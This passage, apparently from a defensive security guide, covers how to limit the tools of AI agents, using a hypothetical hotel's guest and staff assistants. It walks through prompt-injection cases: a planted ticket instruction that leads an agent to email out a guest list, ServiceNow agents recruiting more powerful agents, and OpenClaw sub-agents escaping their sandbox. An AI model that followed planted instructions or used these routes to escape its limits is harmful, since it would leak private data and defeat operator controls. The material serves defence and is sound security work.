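authorise(context, tool, args):       # no outside caller can reach this
    if tool not in registry[context]: refuse
    id = new_random_id()
    records[id] = (context, tool, args, now + 60 seconds)
    return id

run(context, id, tool, args):         # every entry point ends here
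    record = records.take(id)         # read and delete in one step
    if record is missing: refuse
    if record.expiry < now: refuse
    if (context, tool, args) != (record.context, record.tool, record.args): refuse
    if tool not in registry[context]: refuse
    return registry[context][tool](record.args)
```

The code that receives the model provider's response calls `authorise` for each tool call in it. If a tool needs approval, the program stores the request. It calls `authorise` with the stored tool and arguments only after a logged-in member of staff has approved the request, so the approval message needs only an identifier and a yes or no. An application that calls a tool directly authorises its own call, subject to the list for that entry point.

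The `take` operation reads and deletes the record in one step so that two copies of a refund request arriving together can't both find it. The last line uses the stored arguments, not the ones that came with the request. The second registry check catches a tool that an administrator has withdrawn in the meantime.

Because each authorisation works only once, the program can't simply run the call again if the connection to the payment provider fails halfway. It has to find out whether the refund went through and then obtain a new authorisation.

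If the program logs the authorisation's identifier with every tool run, an engineer can also search the logs for runs that lack one. trackr.live recommends searching an agent's traces for tool runs with no earlier model call in the same turn. It offers a sample search but acknowledges that the sample compares only the first model call with the first tool run, so one genuine call at the start of a trace hides any forged one after it. A search for the wrong event name returns nothing whether or not there are forged calls.

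### AgentCap: a signed token for each request

In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) built an authorisation layer from signed tokens, a modern version of Hardy's capability. The agent reaches its MCP tools only through a wrapper. When the model proposes a call, it also declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine outside the model then checks seven conditions. These cover the agent's standing, the declared intent, the source of sensitive arguments, whether required earlier steps have taken place, and whether the new permission would form a forbidden combination with one the session already holds.

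If every condition holds, the engine issues a token for one action and resource, bound to that agent, session and intent, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A gateway verifies the token just before it forwards the call. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. An agent can pass a token to an agent it supervises, but only for the same action and resource, and the passed token cannot have a longer lifetime or allow more calls.

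The token doesn't contain the exact arguments. When the engine issues the token, it checks the arguments that the policy marks as sensitive, such as a payment's recipient. The procedure above is stricter because it compares every argument again at execution. The token design also assumes that nobody can bypass the wrapper, which may not hold in practice. AWS warns that its gateway's policies have no effect if a caller can reach the agent's runtime directly, so the operator has to configure the runtime to accept requests only from the gateway.

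Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work) and InjecAgent (1,054 attacked cases). They ran each model on the same tasks with and without AgentCap and counted how often the attacker's action went through.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without | With AgentCap |
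|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

On tasks with no attack, AgentCap lowered the completion rate by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

These results are strong, but each figure comes from a single run. Zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, and that bound applies only to attacks like those in the collection, not to an attacker who studies the policy and adapts. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, and finalized them before the test. A hotel has to write its policy without knowing what staff will ask for next month, so its policy would probably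 block more legitimate work or leave more gaps.

AgentCap's trust score needs care on a public agent. Each agent starts at 0.8 by default, and its score falls by 30% after every refused call. After three refusals in a row the score is 0.27, and AgentCap shuts the agent off from its tools. Since a model may retry a refused call, an innocent mistake could also lead to a shutoff. After a single refusal the score is 0.56, and by the published formula the agent needs 79 normal actions to get back to the 0.8 that the sample policy requires for payments. If all the hotel's visitors shared one agent identity, any of them could disable the assistant for the rest.

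### SafeHarness: a token for each tool

*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) issues a signed token at the start of a session for each tool the agent may use. Each token has an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. SafeHarness also sorts tools into five levels of risk and withdraws the riskier ones when it detects an attack. It has three other layers of defence: one filters incoming text, one judges each proposed call, and one takes snapshots so that the agent can return to an earlier state after an attack.

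A SafeHarness token applies to a tool rather than to a particular call. A `send_email` token with five calls left would cover any five emails, including a forged one, unless another layer stopped it. The token limits the damage a compromised session can do, but it wouldn't by itself have prevented the attacks in CoreBreak.

Lin and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on the first 200 of Agent-SafetyBench's 2,000 tasks, in two modes and three types of agent program. They tested each combination with no attack and with five kinds of attack. In the simplest program, with the model in its ordinary mode, attacks succeeded 49.2% of the time without protection and 26.4% with SafeHarness. Adding only a safety policy to the system prompt lowered the rate to 38.7%, nearly half of SafeHarness's improvement. In a program where a second agent reviews the first one's actions, SafeHarness lowered attack success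 from 39.4% to 20.2%, but the share of tasks with a meaningful response also fell, from 86.5% to 77.9%.

The figures measure all four layers together, so they don't show how much the tokens contributed. The tools were simulated, and a language model judged whether each outcome was safe. One of the attacks inserts a false conversation in which the user has already authorised dangerous operations. It resembles the forged history in Strands, but this attack succeeds only if the model reads the false conversation and acts on it. With SafeHarness on, the agent in the program with a persistent memory still behaved unsafely in about 56% of these cases.

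### When the model itself has been misled

An authorisation record shows that a model turn produced the call, but not that anyone wanted it. If the operations assistant follows the planted request in the broken-lamp ticket and calls `send_email`, the hotel's software records a valid authorisation for a real staff session. Because the tool and arguments match the record and the record is fresh, the software sends the email.

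AgentCap's check on where arguments come from gives more protection than its declared intent, because a misled model also writes the declaration. The policy labels the user's instructions as trusted and text such as a ticket's description as untrusted, and the engine refuses a sensitive argument that appears only in untrusted text. An outside address that the receptionist never mentioned would fail this check.

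Suresh and Gao sort the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o into three groups. In the first, the attacker wanted a false answer rather than an action, so there was no tool call to stop. In the second, the policy hadn't marked the argument the attacker chose as sensitive. In the third, the planted value had arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

Better labels would close the last two gaps, but some ordinary requests don't fit the labels. A receptionist may ask the assistant to reply to the address that a guest gave in his ticket. That address appears only in untrusted text, so a strict policy blocks a reasonable email. If the hotel makes an exception for the ticket's address field, whoever files a ticket chooses where the reply goes, so the policy must also limit what the reply may contain.

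## Nested calls through other agents, scripts and scheduled jobs

An authorisation record covers one call. If that call starts something that can itself call tools, the dispatcher may approve the first call correctly and then run a dozen more under different rules. The hotel's `spawn_agent` tool does this openly. Other tools can do it less visibly, for example by running a script that calls tools, saving a job for a scheduler to run at night, or triggering a hook when they change a record.

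When an agent starts another agent, a script or a scheduled job, the program has to give the new run a set of tools. It may copy the tools of the run that started it, load the tools configured for the new agent, or fall back on the full registry. In the last two cases, a public agent with a few harmless tools can trigger calls to private ones.

### Counting what a run can set off

The reach of a context a, written R(a), is the set of all tools that can run because of something a does, including tools that run inside anything it starts. With E(a) for its effective set, reach is the smallest solution of

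R(a) = E(a) ∪ ⋃ R(b)

where the large union covers every context b that a can start. To compute it, begin with R(a) = E(a) for every context. Then add to each context's set the sets of the contexts it can start, and repeat until no set grows.

The word "smallest" matters when two contexts can start each other. Suppose a booking agent and a billing agent can start each other, and neither has `run_shell`. The equations would still hold with `run_shell` in both reaches, because each agent would appear to get it from the other, but the smallest solution leaves it out.

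Suppose the hotel adds a twelfth tool, `ask_specialist`, for questions the guest assistant can't answer. The tool takes a question in ordinary words and starts a second agent to handle it. The developer didn't write a tool list for the second agent, so it loads the full registry. The hotel reviews `ask_specialist`, sees only a tool for asking questions, and adds it to the public set P.

| | Guest assistant's effective set | What it can start | Its reach |
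|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 tools | Nothing | 3 tools |
| After | 4 tools | The specialist, which has all 12 tools | 12 tools |

The condition E ⊆ P still holds after the change, because the hotel has approved all four tools that the guest assistant can call. But a visitor can get the guest assistant to forward a refund demand to the specialist as a question, and the specialist can then call `refund_payment`. The dispatcher allows both calls because each tool is in the effective set of the context that requested it. The hotel needs the stronger condition R ⊆ P, which fails here because eight tools in R are not in P.

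The question the specialist receives contains a visitor's text, so the specialist's run is also a public context, even if the program labels it as trusted. Its model might refuse an odd refund, but that possibility doesn't reduce reach, because we assume an attacker can make a public model request anything.

### One missing rule on several paths

OpenClaw's tool for starting another agent is `sessions_spawn`, which some callers could also reach over the web without a model. According to *GHSA-P7GR-F84W-HQG5* (GCVE, 2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, a sandboxed session could start an unconfined child under an agent whose sandbox was off. This required a gateway with both kinds of agent and permission for the sandboxed agent to start the unsandboxed one. OpenClaw now blocks sandboxed sessions from starting unsandboxed children.

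That was the first of a series. Each defect below let a run escape a limit that should have applied to it:

| Defect | Path | Limit that didn't carry over | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32048 | `sessions_spawn` with another agent as the target | Sandbox | Up to 2026.2.26 | 2026.3.1 |
| GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3 | `sessions_spawn` with the ACP runtime | Sandbox | Up to 2026.3.1 | 2026.3.2 |
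| GHSA-9q36-67vc-rrwg | The chat command `/acp spawn` | Sandbox | Before 2026.3.7 | 2026.3.7 |
| GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff | Steering a run that already exists | Sandbox and tool policy | Up to 2026.3.8 | 2026.3.11 |
| CVE-2026-44997 | Child sessions on the ACP runtime | Depth, number of children, control scope, permitted target agents | Up to 2026.4.21 | 2026.4.22 |
| GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf | Session start through a bundled MCP connection | List of denied execution tools | Before 2026.5.12 | 2026.5.12 |
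| CVE-2026-62202 | Isolated scheduled jobs | Denied execution tools | 2026.6.1 up to, but not including, 2026.6.9 | 2026.6.9 |

The second defect also involved `sessions_spawn`, which can start a child in OpenClaw's own sub-agent runtime or through ACP, the protocol for attaching other agent programs. According to Endor Labs' *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3*, the cause was that the sub-agent runtime enforced the parent's sandbox but the ACP runtime had no equivalent check. OpenClaw now refuses every ACP start from a sandboxed session. It also refuses any request for a sandboxed ACP child, rather than starting the child without a sandbox.

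GitLab's *GHSA-9q36-67vc-rrwg* (2026) explains that the tool now had a check, but the chat command `/acp spawn` still skipped it by starting the ACP runtime directly. A copy of GitHub's *GHSA-9q36-67vc-rrwg* (2026) says the fix put the check into one shared guard that both the tool and the command use. The developers added a test to confirm that a sandboxed request fails, and left the behaviour of unsandboxed requests unchanged.

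The fourth defect let a sub-agent control agents it hadn't started. According to OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026), leaf sub-agents, which have no children of their own, kept a tool for controlling sub-agents, and OpenClaw checked their requests against the parent's authority instead of their own. A sandboxed leaf sub-agent could therefore redirect or kill a sibling that had broader tools. OpenClaw removed the control tool from leaf sub-agents by default and now lets a run control only its own descendants. In the reach formula, "can start" therefore has to include "can give new instructions to". Otherwise the formula would count only the leaf sub-agent's own tools and omit the sibling's tools it could use.

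Even with the sandbox checks in place, ACP children could start without other limits, which GCVE's *GHSA-Q3JJ-46PQ-826R* (2026) lists as maximum depth, the number of children, the scope of control and the agents a child may target. A later entry, OffSeq's *GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf*, describes a session that could start without its list of denied execution tools. Another, OSV's *CVE-2026-62202* (2026), describes scheduled jobs that gave such tools back to less trusted callers.

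In each case, a new run must not escape the limits of the run that requested it. Checks for this were repeatedly missing because the program had several ways to start a run and several limits to pass on, and developers added the checks one combination at a time. Five paths (the sub-agent runtime, the ACP runtime, the chat command, the bundled connection and the scheduler) and six limits (sandbox, denied tools, depth, number of children, control scope and permitted targets) already make thirty combinations, and fixing one does not show that the other twenty-nine are checked correctly.

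Having one function create every run would be safer. The function would require the requester's context as an argument, work out all the limits together, and refuse to create a run if the context is missing. A developer adding a sixth path would then have to call that function or write a second one, which a reviewer could spot.

These advisories are consistent with OpenClaw's refusal to support mutually hostile users on one gateway. GitLab's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* (2026), about a sandboxed parent that passed a real folder path to its child, explains that the developers trust authenticated operators and installed plugins unless a separate boundary, such as a sandbox or an allowlist, is crossed, as happens when a child escapes its parent's sandbox.

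### Jobs and hooks that run later

Scheduled jobs are harder to restrict because the run that created a job may have ended before the job starts. The program therefore has to save the run's tool limits with the job. When the job runs, it should get only the tools that its creator could use when saving it and that the current policy still allows. If the hotel saved a job without these limits, a guest's request for an 8 a.m. reminder could start an agent with the scheduler's own tools.

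A label can go missing in the same way as a limit. OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026) describes a case in which a webhook could trigger a scheduled agent, and OpenClaw before version 2026.4.20 could record that agent's output as a trusted system event. The next model to read the outsider's text then received it as a message from the program itself, which makes a planted instruction more persuasive. The public label therefore has to follow the output as well as the run.

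The calculation of reach should also include hooks. If the hotel's software emails housekeeping whenever someone files a ticket, `create_ticket` can trigger an email even though no model requests `send_email`. The email may be harmless, with a fixed recipient and wording, but the hotel has to check that before it counts `create_ticket` as a tool that only files tickets.

OpenClaw's current rules cover more of these paths. Its *Sub-agent tool policy* says that a sub-agent starts with the policy of its parent or of the target agent, and that explicit denials and inherited restrictions still apply. OpenClaw then removes some tools from every sub-agent, including `gateway`, `cron`, `message` and `sessions_send`. It recalculates these removals on every turn, and no allow rule can override them. A sub-agent therefore can't schedule a job to run after it finishes.

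An agent's tool policy determines whether it can delegate. The `coding` profile includes `sessions_spawn`, while `messaging` and `minimal` don't. An operator who gives a public agent the `coding` profile because it sounds suitable also lets it start other agents. OpenClaw's `/tools` command lists the tools in effect for a session.

### Five severity scores for one defect

Published severity scores for CVE-2026-32048 range from 5.8 to 9.9 out of 10. GitLab's database has two entries for the defect, *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026) with a score of 5.8 and *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) with 7.5. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026), lists VulnCheck's scores of 7.5 and 7.7 on two versions of the scale. Intruder, a security company that republishes vulnerability records, shows 9.9.

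The scale combines answers to a few questions, and the assessors answered them differently:

| Question | Score of 5.8 | Score of 7.5 | Score of 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the attack difficult? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the attacker need some access first? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the harm reach beyond the faulty component? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How much can the attacker read? | Nothing | Everything | Everything |
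| How much can the attacker change? | A little | Everything | Everything |
| Can the attacker stop the system? | No | Yes | Yes |

The lowest score seems to reflect the loss of the sandbox itself, and the highest what someone could do on the host afterwards. Either reading is defensible. None of the scores can reflect whether a particular gateway has an unsandboxed agent, or whether the sandboxed agent may start it. An operator can check both by computing the sandboxed agent's reach. If the sandboxed agent can't start an unsandboxed one, the defect adds nothing. If it can, and the unsandboxed agent has a shell, the operator should probably treat the defect as critical. CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the defect in March 2026.

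The severity of the fifth defect in the series is also unclear. OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) lists VulnCheck's score of 2.3, which is low, but GitHub rates the defect as moderate.

### Agents that recruit each other at ServiceNow

The missing inheritance in OpenClaw was a defect, but a similar result came from the default settings of a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks, and Now Assist is a feature that includes AI agents. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that a planted instruction could make a harmless Now Assist agent recruit a more powerful one.

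Aaron Costello, who led the research, traced this to three defaults. The standard language model supports agent discovery, which lets the software find another agent when the first can't complete a task alone. Agents published to the same channel automatically join the same team. A newly published agent is discoverable unless someone changes the setting. A component called the Orchestrator then searches the team for the most suitable agent.

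Costello set up two standard agents that only an administrator could use. One read help-desk tickets to categorise them, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and filed a ticket as that user with instructions hidden in its description. When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, the second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the one the user had filed, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

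The agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task, not those of the user who had written the text. Access rules that stopped the user from opening the confidential ticket therefore didn't stop the agents. The software can't automatically reduce the agents' privileges to the user's, because it would have to trace each action to the sentence of the ticket that had led to it.

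ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks. The Hacker News (2025) reported the same response. Costello also describes the cause as configuration, not a bug in the AI. But by default, every discoverable agent on a team can reach the tools of all the others. If a company adds an agent that can assign roles, the ticket categoriser can then assign roles through it, even though nobody has changed the categoriser's settings.

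AppOmni recommends separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task, which shrinks that combined set. For powerful tools, it also recommends supervised mode, in which a person confirms each action. One system property, off by default, can override supervised mode and make an agent run all its tools without confirmation. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Still, it describes the experiment in enough detail for a ServiceNow customer to repeat it in a test system.

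### Scripts that call tools

Some agents write a short program instead of requesting tools one at a time. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how Claude writes Python code that calls the application's tools as functions and runs in a container on Anthropic's side. When the code calls one of these functions, Anthropic sends the application a tool request, and the code pauses until the application runs the tool and returns the result. One script can check the expenses of 20 employees and report only those who overspent, where direct calls would need 20 trips through the model.

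These calls pass through the hotel's dispatcher, unlike Anthropic's web search. If the dispatcher checks each call against the guests' table, a script can't use any tool that the model couldn't have requested directly.

A field called `allowed_callers` sets whether Claude should call a tool directly, from code or either way. The default is direct calls only. Anthropic's *Tool reference* says in one table that the field restricts callers, but both pages describe a list that names only one kind of caller as guidance to Claude. To enforce a firm rule, an application should check the `caller` field in every tool request and refuse requests from the wrong kind of caller. That field identifies the script that made the call but not whether a visitor or a receptionist began the conversation, so it can't replace the context.

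Code can't call tools from Anthropic's MCP connector, or the toolsets for operating a computer or a browser. For the tools it can call, an application has to allow for several differences:

- Anthropic's strict mode, which guarantees that arguments match a tool's schema, doesn't work with calls from code. The dispatcher has to validate them itself.
- A loop can file hundreds of tickets before the model produces another word. The hotel's limit on tickets should therefore count calls per visitor, not per turn.
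- When the application returns a result, it has to send the list of tools again, and the running code can use whatever is on that list. The hotel must build it from the guests' registry each time.
- The code waits about four minutes for a result. After that the call fails, and Claude typically tries again. If the duty manager takes six minutes to approve a refund, there may be two requests for the same refund, so the hotel should cancel the first when it times out.

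A script on the hotel's own server is more dangerous. If `run_shell` starts a Python program that imports the hotel's tool functions, the program can call them without going through the dispatcher. Such scripts should send their calls back to the dispatcher under an identity tied to the run that started the script, and hold no passwords of their own.

### Giving a child no more than its parent has

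The most direct remedy is to give a child only the tools that both it and its parent may use. If a starts b, the program computes

E′(b) = E(b) ∩ E′(a)

where E is the configured set and E′ is the set that the program really grants. For the first run in a chain, the two are the same. Nothing that a run starts can then have a tool that the run itself lacks, so R(a) = E′(a), however long the chain becomes.

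The formula has to use the parent's reduced set. Suppose the guest assistant starts the specialist, which is configured with twelve tools but runs with four. The specialist then starts a third agent, configured with the same twelve tools. If the program compared the third agent's set with the specialist's configured set, the third agent would get all twelve.

The child has to inherit the parent's folder, credentials and sandbox as well as its tool names, because the same tool can have different access in each agent. For example, `read_file` might open one public folder for the parent and the whole server for the child. The child also needs a limit on the depth of nested calls. `ask_specialist` is one of the four tools it inherits, so a visitor could start a chain in which each specialist starts another at the hotel's expense.

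The drawback is that the specialist can't look up or change anything that the guest assistant couldn't. It can still be useful, for example to compare prices for thirty pairs of dates without filling up the main conversation, or to answer a hard question about the cancellation rules with a slower and better model. But if a guest asks whether the hotel can extend her checkout, and the answer requires a booking record that the guest assistant can't open, a specialist with inherited tools can't open it either.

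### A fixed service instead of a second agent

The hotel could write one function for that request, `request_late_checkout`. Its only argument is the hour, which must be 12, 13 or 14. The software supplies the booking from the guest's verified session. The function checks whether the room is free, changes the checkout time if it is, and returns "granted" or "refused".

This function holds a database login that the guest assistant doesn't have, so it does something that intersection would forbid. It is also a deputy with its own authority, like the compiler in Hardy's story. But the guest can't name the record it acts on, and no model reads her words to decide what to do. An engineer can try all three valid calls for a booking, whereas the argument to `ask_specialist` could be any sentence.

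The hotel replaces `ask_specialist` with one approved operation that starts nothing else, so the guest assistant's effective set and its reach are the same four tools. This holds only while the service stays fixed. If somebody later adds a free-text `note` field and has an agent read the notes, the service again passes a stranger's words to a model, and the hotel has to add that agent's tools to the guest assistant's reach.

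Intersection fits when the child needs more time, more context or a different model, but no more authority. A fixed service fits when guests often need a particular privileged result that a programmer can specify in advance. Each new service takes development work and can contain ordinary bugs, so a hotel is unlikely to write one for a request that arrives twice a year. For rare requests that need both judgement and authority, the guest assistant can file a ticket and leave the decision to a person.

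### Permissions that combine across agents

Reach covers what one run can start or direct, but agents can also affect each other without either starting the other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, July 2026) proposes a broader calculation, in which an agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permitted actions together with those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. This calculation combines actions in the same way as reach but uses a different list of connections.

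Parisel counts two kinds of influence between agents. One agent can influence another if it can write to a resource that the other can read. Two agents that can communicate directly influence each other, even if only one of them assigns tasks, because the reply can contain a planted instruction. The reach formula has an arrow from the guest assistant to the specialist, and Parisel's graph would also have one from the specialist to the guest assistant.

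The calculation can also reveal a weak approval process. Suppose one hotel agent requests refunds and a second approves them after reading the first agent's written reasons. Neither can approve its own request, but the first can influence the second through the text of its reasons, a pattern Parisel calls decision manipulation. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would not reveal this problem.

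To keep the graph manageable, Parisel ignores connections between agents whose permissions lie close together in the company's structure. The distance between two resources is ½ if they share only the top of the organisation chart, and each further level they share divides it by four, giving ⅛, 1/32 and 1/128. A multiplier between 1 and 2 raises this distance for sensitive resources. Parisel keeps a connection if the largest relevant distance between the two agents' permissions reaches a threshold θ, which the company chooses.

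In an invented company with ten agents, Parisel finds five connections through shared resources and sets the cut-off θ at 0.21875, the distance between sensitive resources in finance and engineering. Four of the connections count. The fifth, from an agent that makes release decisions to the agent that requests them, drops out because its distance is only about 0.014, although Parisel calls the contact between them genuine. For a company with hundreds of agents, such a cut-off may be the only way to get a list short enough to review. It works poorly for separating public tools from private ones, because a guest assistant and a payments agent could belong to the same small department, and a connection between them could then be dropped. Setting θ to zero keeps every connection.

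Parisel doesn't test a real system, and says that a path in the graph doesn't prove that anyone could carry out an attack along it. The method will therefore raise false alarms, and somebody has to examine each path by hand. This is quick for a hotel with two assistants. The method also finds a path that reach misses, through tickets that the guest assistant can write and the operations assistant can read. With θ at zero, the guest assistant's effective autonomy already covered all eleven tools before anyone added `ask_specialist`.

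## Planted instructions that cross from public to private

A guest's words can reach a staff tool even if the guest assistant never starts another agent. The broken-lamp ticket does this when a receptionist asks for a summary of the new tickets. If the operations assistant follows the planted sentence and emails out the guest list, the hotel's program runs four calls in all:

| Call | Which assistant makes it | May it use this tool? | Whose text has the model read? |
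|---|---|---|---|
| `create_ticket` | Guest assistant | Yes | The guest's |
| `read_ticket` | Operations assistant | Yes | The receptionist's |
| `read_file` | Operations assistant | Yes | The receptionist's and the guest's |
| `send_email` | Operations assistant | Yes | The receptionist's and the guest's |

The guest assistant's effective set and reach are both still inside P, the public set. Separate registries can't prevent this attack because it depends on what the staff model reads, not on which tools the guest assistant has.

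### Following the text instead of the calls

Surapani and colleagues recommend drawing two graphs. A delegation graph records who passed authority to whom. A provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. For the hotel they look like this:

```
Delegation:
  guest        -> guest assistant
  receptionist -> operations assistant

Provenance:
  guest -> guest assistant -> ticket database -> operations assistant -> outgoing mail
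```

Only the provenance graph connects the two assistants, through the ticket database. Surapani and colleagues argue that a program needs both graphs to decide whether to allow a tool call. The delegation graph shows what authority is available, and the provenance graph shows whether the text that led to the call may trigger the use of that authority.

An engineer can trace the guest's text much as they trace reach. Let U be the smallest set that contains every public run, and every database, file or run that can receive text from a member of U. At the hotel, U contains the guest assistant, the ticket database and any staff run that opens a ticket. If the operations assistant saves its summary in a shift log, U also contains the log and every run that reads it. The program should track individual runs. Otherwise the whole operations assistant would count as untrusted after the first ticket,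 including staff sessions that are still clean because they have opened no ticket, log or outside email.

This kind of failure is common. Christodorescu and colleagues sorted eleven real attacks on agents by the security principles each one violated, and the attacks violated secure information flow more often than any other principle.

### Withholding tools from runs that read outsiders' text

In June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can use an agent that has all three to steal data, so the remedy is to remove one. The operations assistant has all three because it can access guest records, read tickets and call `send_email`.

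Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, sets a similar limit for each session. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, and the hotel needs the broader version because a planted request for a refund can do harm without sending data out.

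The dispatcher can enforce such a rule. Let C be the hotel's list of consequential tools, meaning those that send data or change records. When `read_ticket` returns a guest's text, the dispatcher computes

E_after = E_before ∖ C

and keeps the smaller set until the session ends, because the text stays in the model's context. The assistant can still summarise the ticket, but it can no longer send mail or issue refunds. `http_request` belongs in C even if staff use it only to fetch pages, since a web address can carry data. The chat window needs attention too. If it loads images from links in the model's answer, a link can carry the guest list out without any tool call.

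In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes combining a limit on what each role can do, a classifier that judges what the task needs, and a list of forbidden tool combinations. The hotel could forbid using both `read_ticket` and `send_email` in the same session.

The drawback is that much of a receptionist's work is reading a message and acting on it. To answer ten tickets, she would have to read them in one session and write the replies in another. If she pasted the assistant's summary into the second session, the planted sentence might go with it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off when a user gives an agent a follow-up task: clearing the agent's context is secure, but it erases what the agent has learned.

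Two of the three properties can also be enough to do damage. Suppose a run reads tickets and can post notices on the hotel's public website but has no private data. A guest could still get it to announce that the hotel has closed.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

An agent usually chooses its next step after reading the result of the last one, so text planted in that result can influence the choice. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an alternative called plan-then-execute. A planner model writes out all the steps from the user's request alone, and a separate executor carries them out.

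For "summarise the new tickets", the plan is to read the tickets and write a summary. Text in a ticket can't add an email step because the plan is complete before the agent opens any tickets. Del Rosario and colleagues also recommend giving the executor only the tool it needs for its current step. In their example, the executor has a calculator while it adds up a total, and gets the email tool only when it reaches the step that sends the result.

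The plan fixes which actions the agent takes, but not the data that passes between them. If the receptionist asks for the summary by email, `send_email` is a legitimate step, and the message may include a phishing link from the ticket. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore add other controls, including filters on outgoing text and human approval for irreversible actions.

Fixed plans also work badly for some requests. "Deal with the new tickets" can't become a list of steps until somebody has read the tickets. The agent could replan after reading them, and Del Rosario and colleagues discuss such loops as a way to recover from errors. But if the planner sees the tickets while replanning, a planted sentence can influence the new steps.

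*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a looser version for coding agents, called CapScope. Before the agent has access to any repository text or tool output, the software turns a prediction of what the task will need into a ceiling on authority for the whole task. The agent can then choose its steps in response to what it finds and give a sub-agent some of its authority, but neither agent can exceed the ceiling. Any authority under the ceiling can still be misused, and a prediction that is too narrow will stop the task.

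### A model without tools that returns only values

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines a fixed plan with a second model that has no tools. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, a quarantined model reads the document and returns a value of a specified type. At the hotel, a program to pass a repair request to maintenance might look like this:

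```
ticket = read_ticket(412)
room   = extract(ticket, room_number)
fault  = extract(ticket, one_of["lamp", "heating", "water", "other"])
send_email(to = MAINTENANCE, body = work_order(room, fault))
```

The quarantined model, which reads the planted sentence, can't call tools. The privileged model can call them through its program, but it never sees the sentence. Only a room number and one of four words can pass from the ticket to the email. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks those records against a policy before every tool call.

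The guest can still lie within the permitted values. He could report a heating fault in someone else's room and send an engineer to the wrong door. If the program handles "heating" and "lamp" differently, his answer also determines which branch runs. A summary for the receptionist has to be free text, so it can contain the planted sentence word for word. The records help prevent the summary from being sent to an outside address, but they can't stop the receptionist from believing it.

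Christodorescu and colleagues group CaMeL with FIDES, another system that writes its solution as code that ordinary program analysis can check. They point out that such designs assume tools with a clear meaning. A policy can readily cover a tool like `refund_payment`, but it is hard to write a useful one for an agent that controls a browser through clicks and keystrokes.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

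Many researchers test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendars, Slack, travel booking and banking. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file.

Each attack in the benchmark pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attacker's text is planted in data the agent will read while doing the task. The original version has 629 such pairs, and a newer one has 949. A common form of the text, called "important instructions", presents the attacker's request as an urgent message from the user.

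After each run, code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. This gives three figures: tasks completed without an attack, tasks completed under attack, and the attack success rate. All three matter because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero without completing any tasks.

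The attack success rate counts every success equally. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* points out that the same label can cover an incorrect draft message and a deleted set of files. A hotel should therefore look at which attacks succeeded as well as how many.

The revised CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The first version reported 67%. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's task completion as very low and says that CaMeL and another defence, AgentArmor, take roughly three to nine times as long as an undefended agent. Its comparison figures come from the other systems' papers, so the versions and models may not match.

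### Narrowing the tools for each task

The operations assistant has eleven tools because staff do many kinds of work, but one request rarely needs more than a few of them. Summarising tickets needs only `read_ticket`. If the program removed the other ten for that request, the assistant could not call `send_email` even if it followed the planted sentence. Deciding which tools a request needs is difficult, and researchers have tried several methods.

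**By type of task.** *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes AgentWarden, a system for OpenClaw. It assigns the user's first message to one of six task types, such as summarisation or email, and denies the tools that type doesn't need. A summarising session gets 4 of OpenClaw's 15 tools. In about 12% of sessions, the classifier isn't confident and the session gets a read-only set. A separate component checks each call and always blocks the shell and the tools that start other agents.

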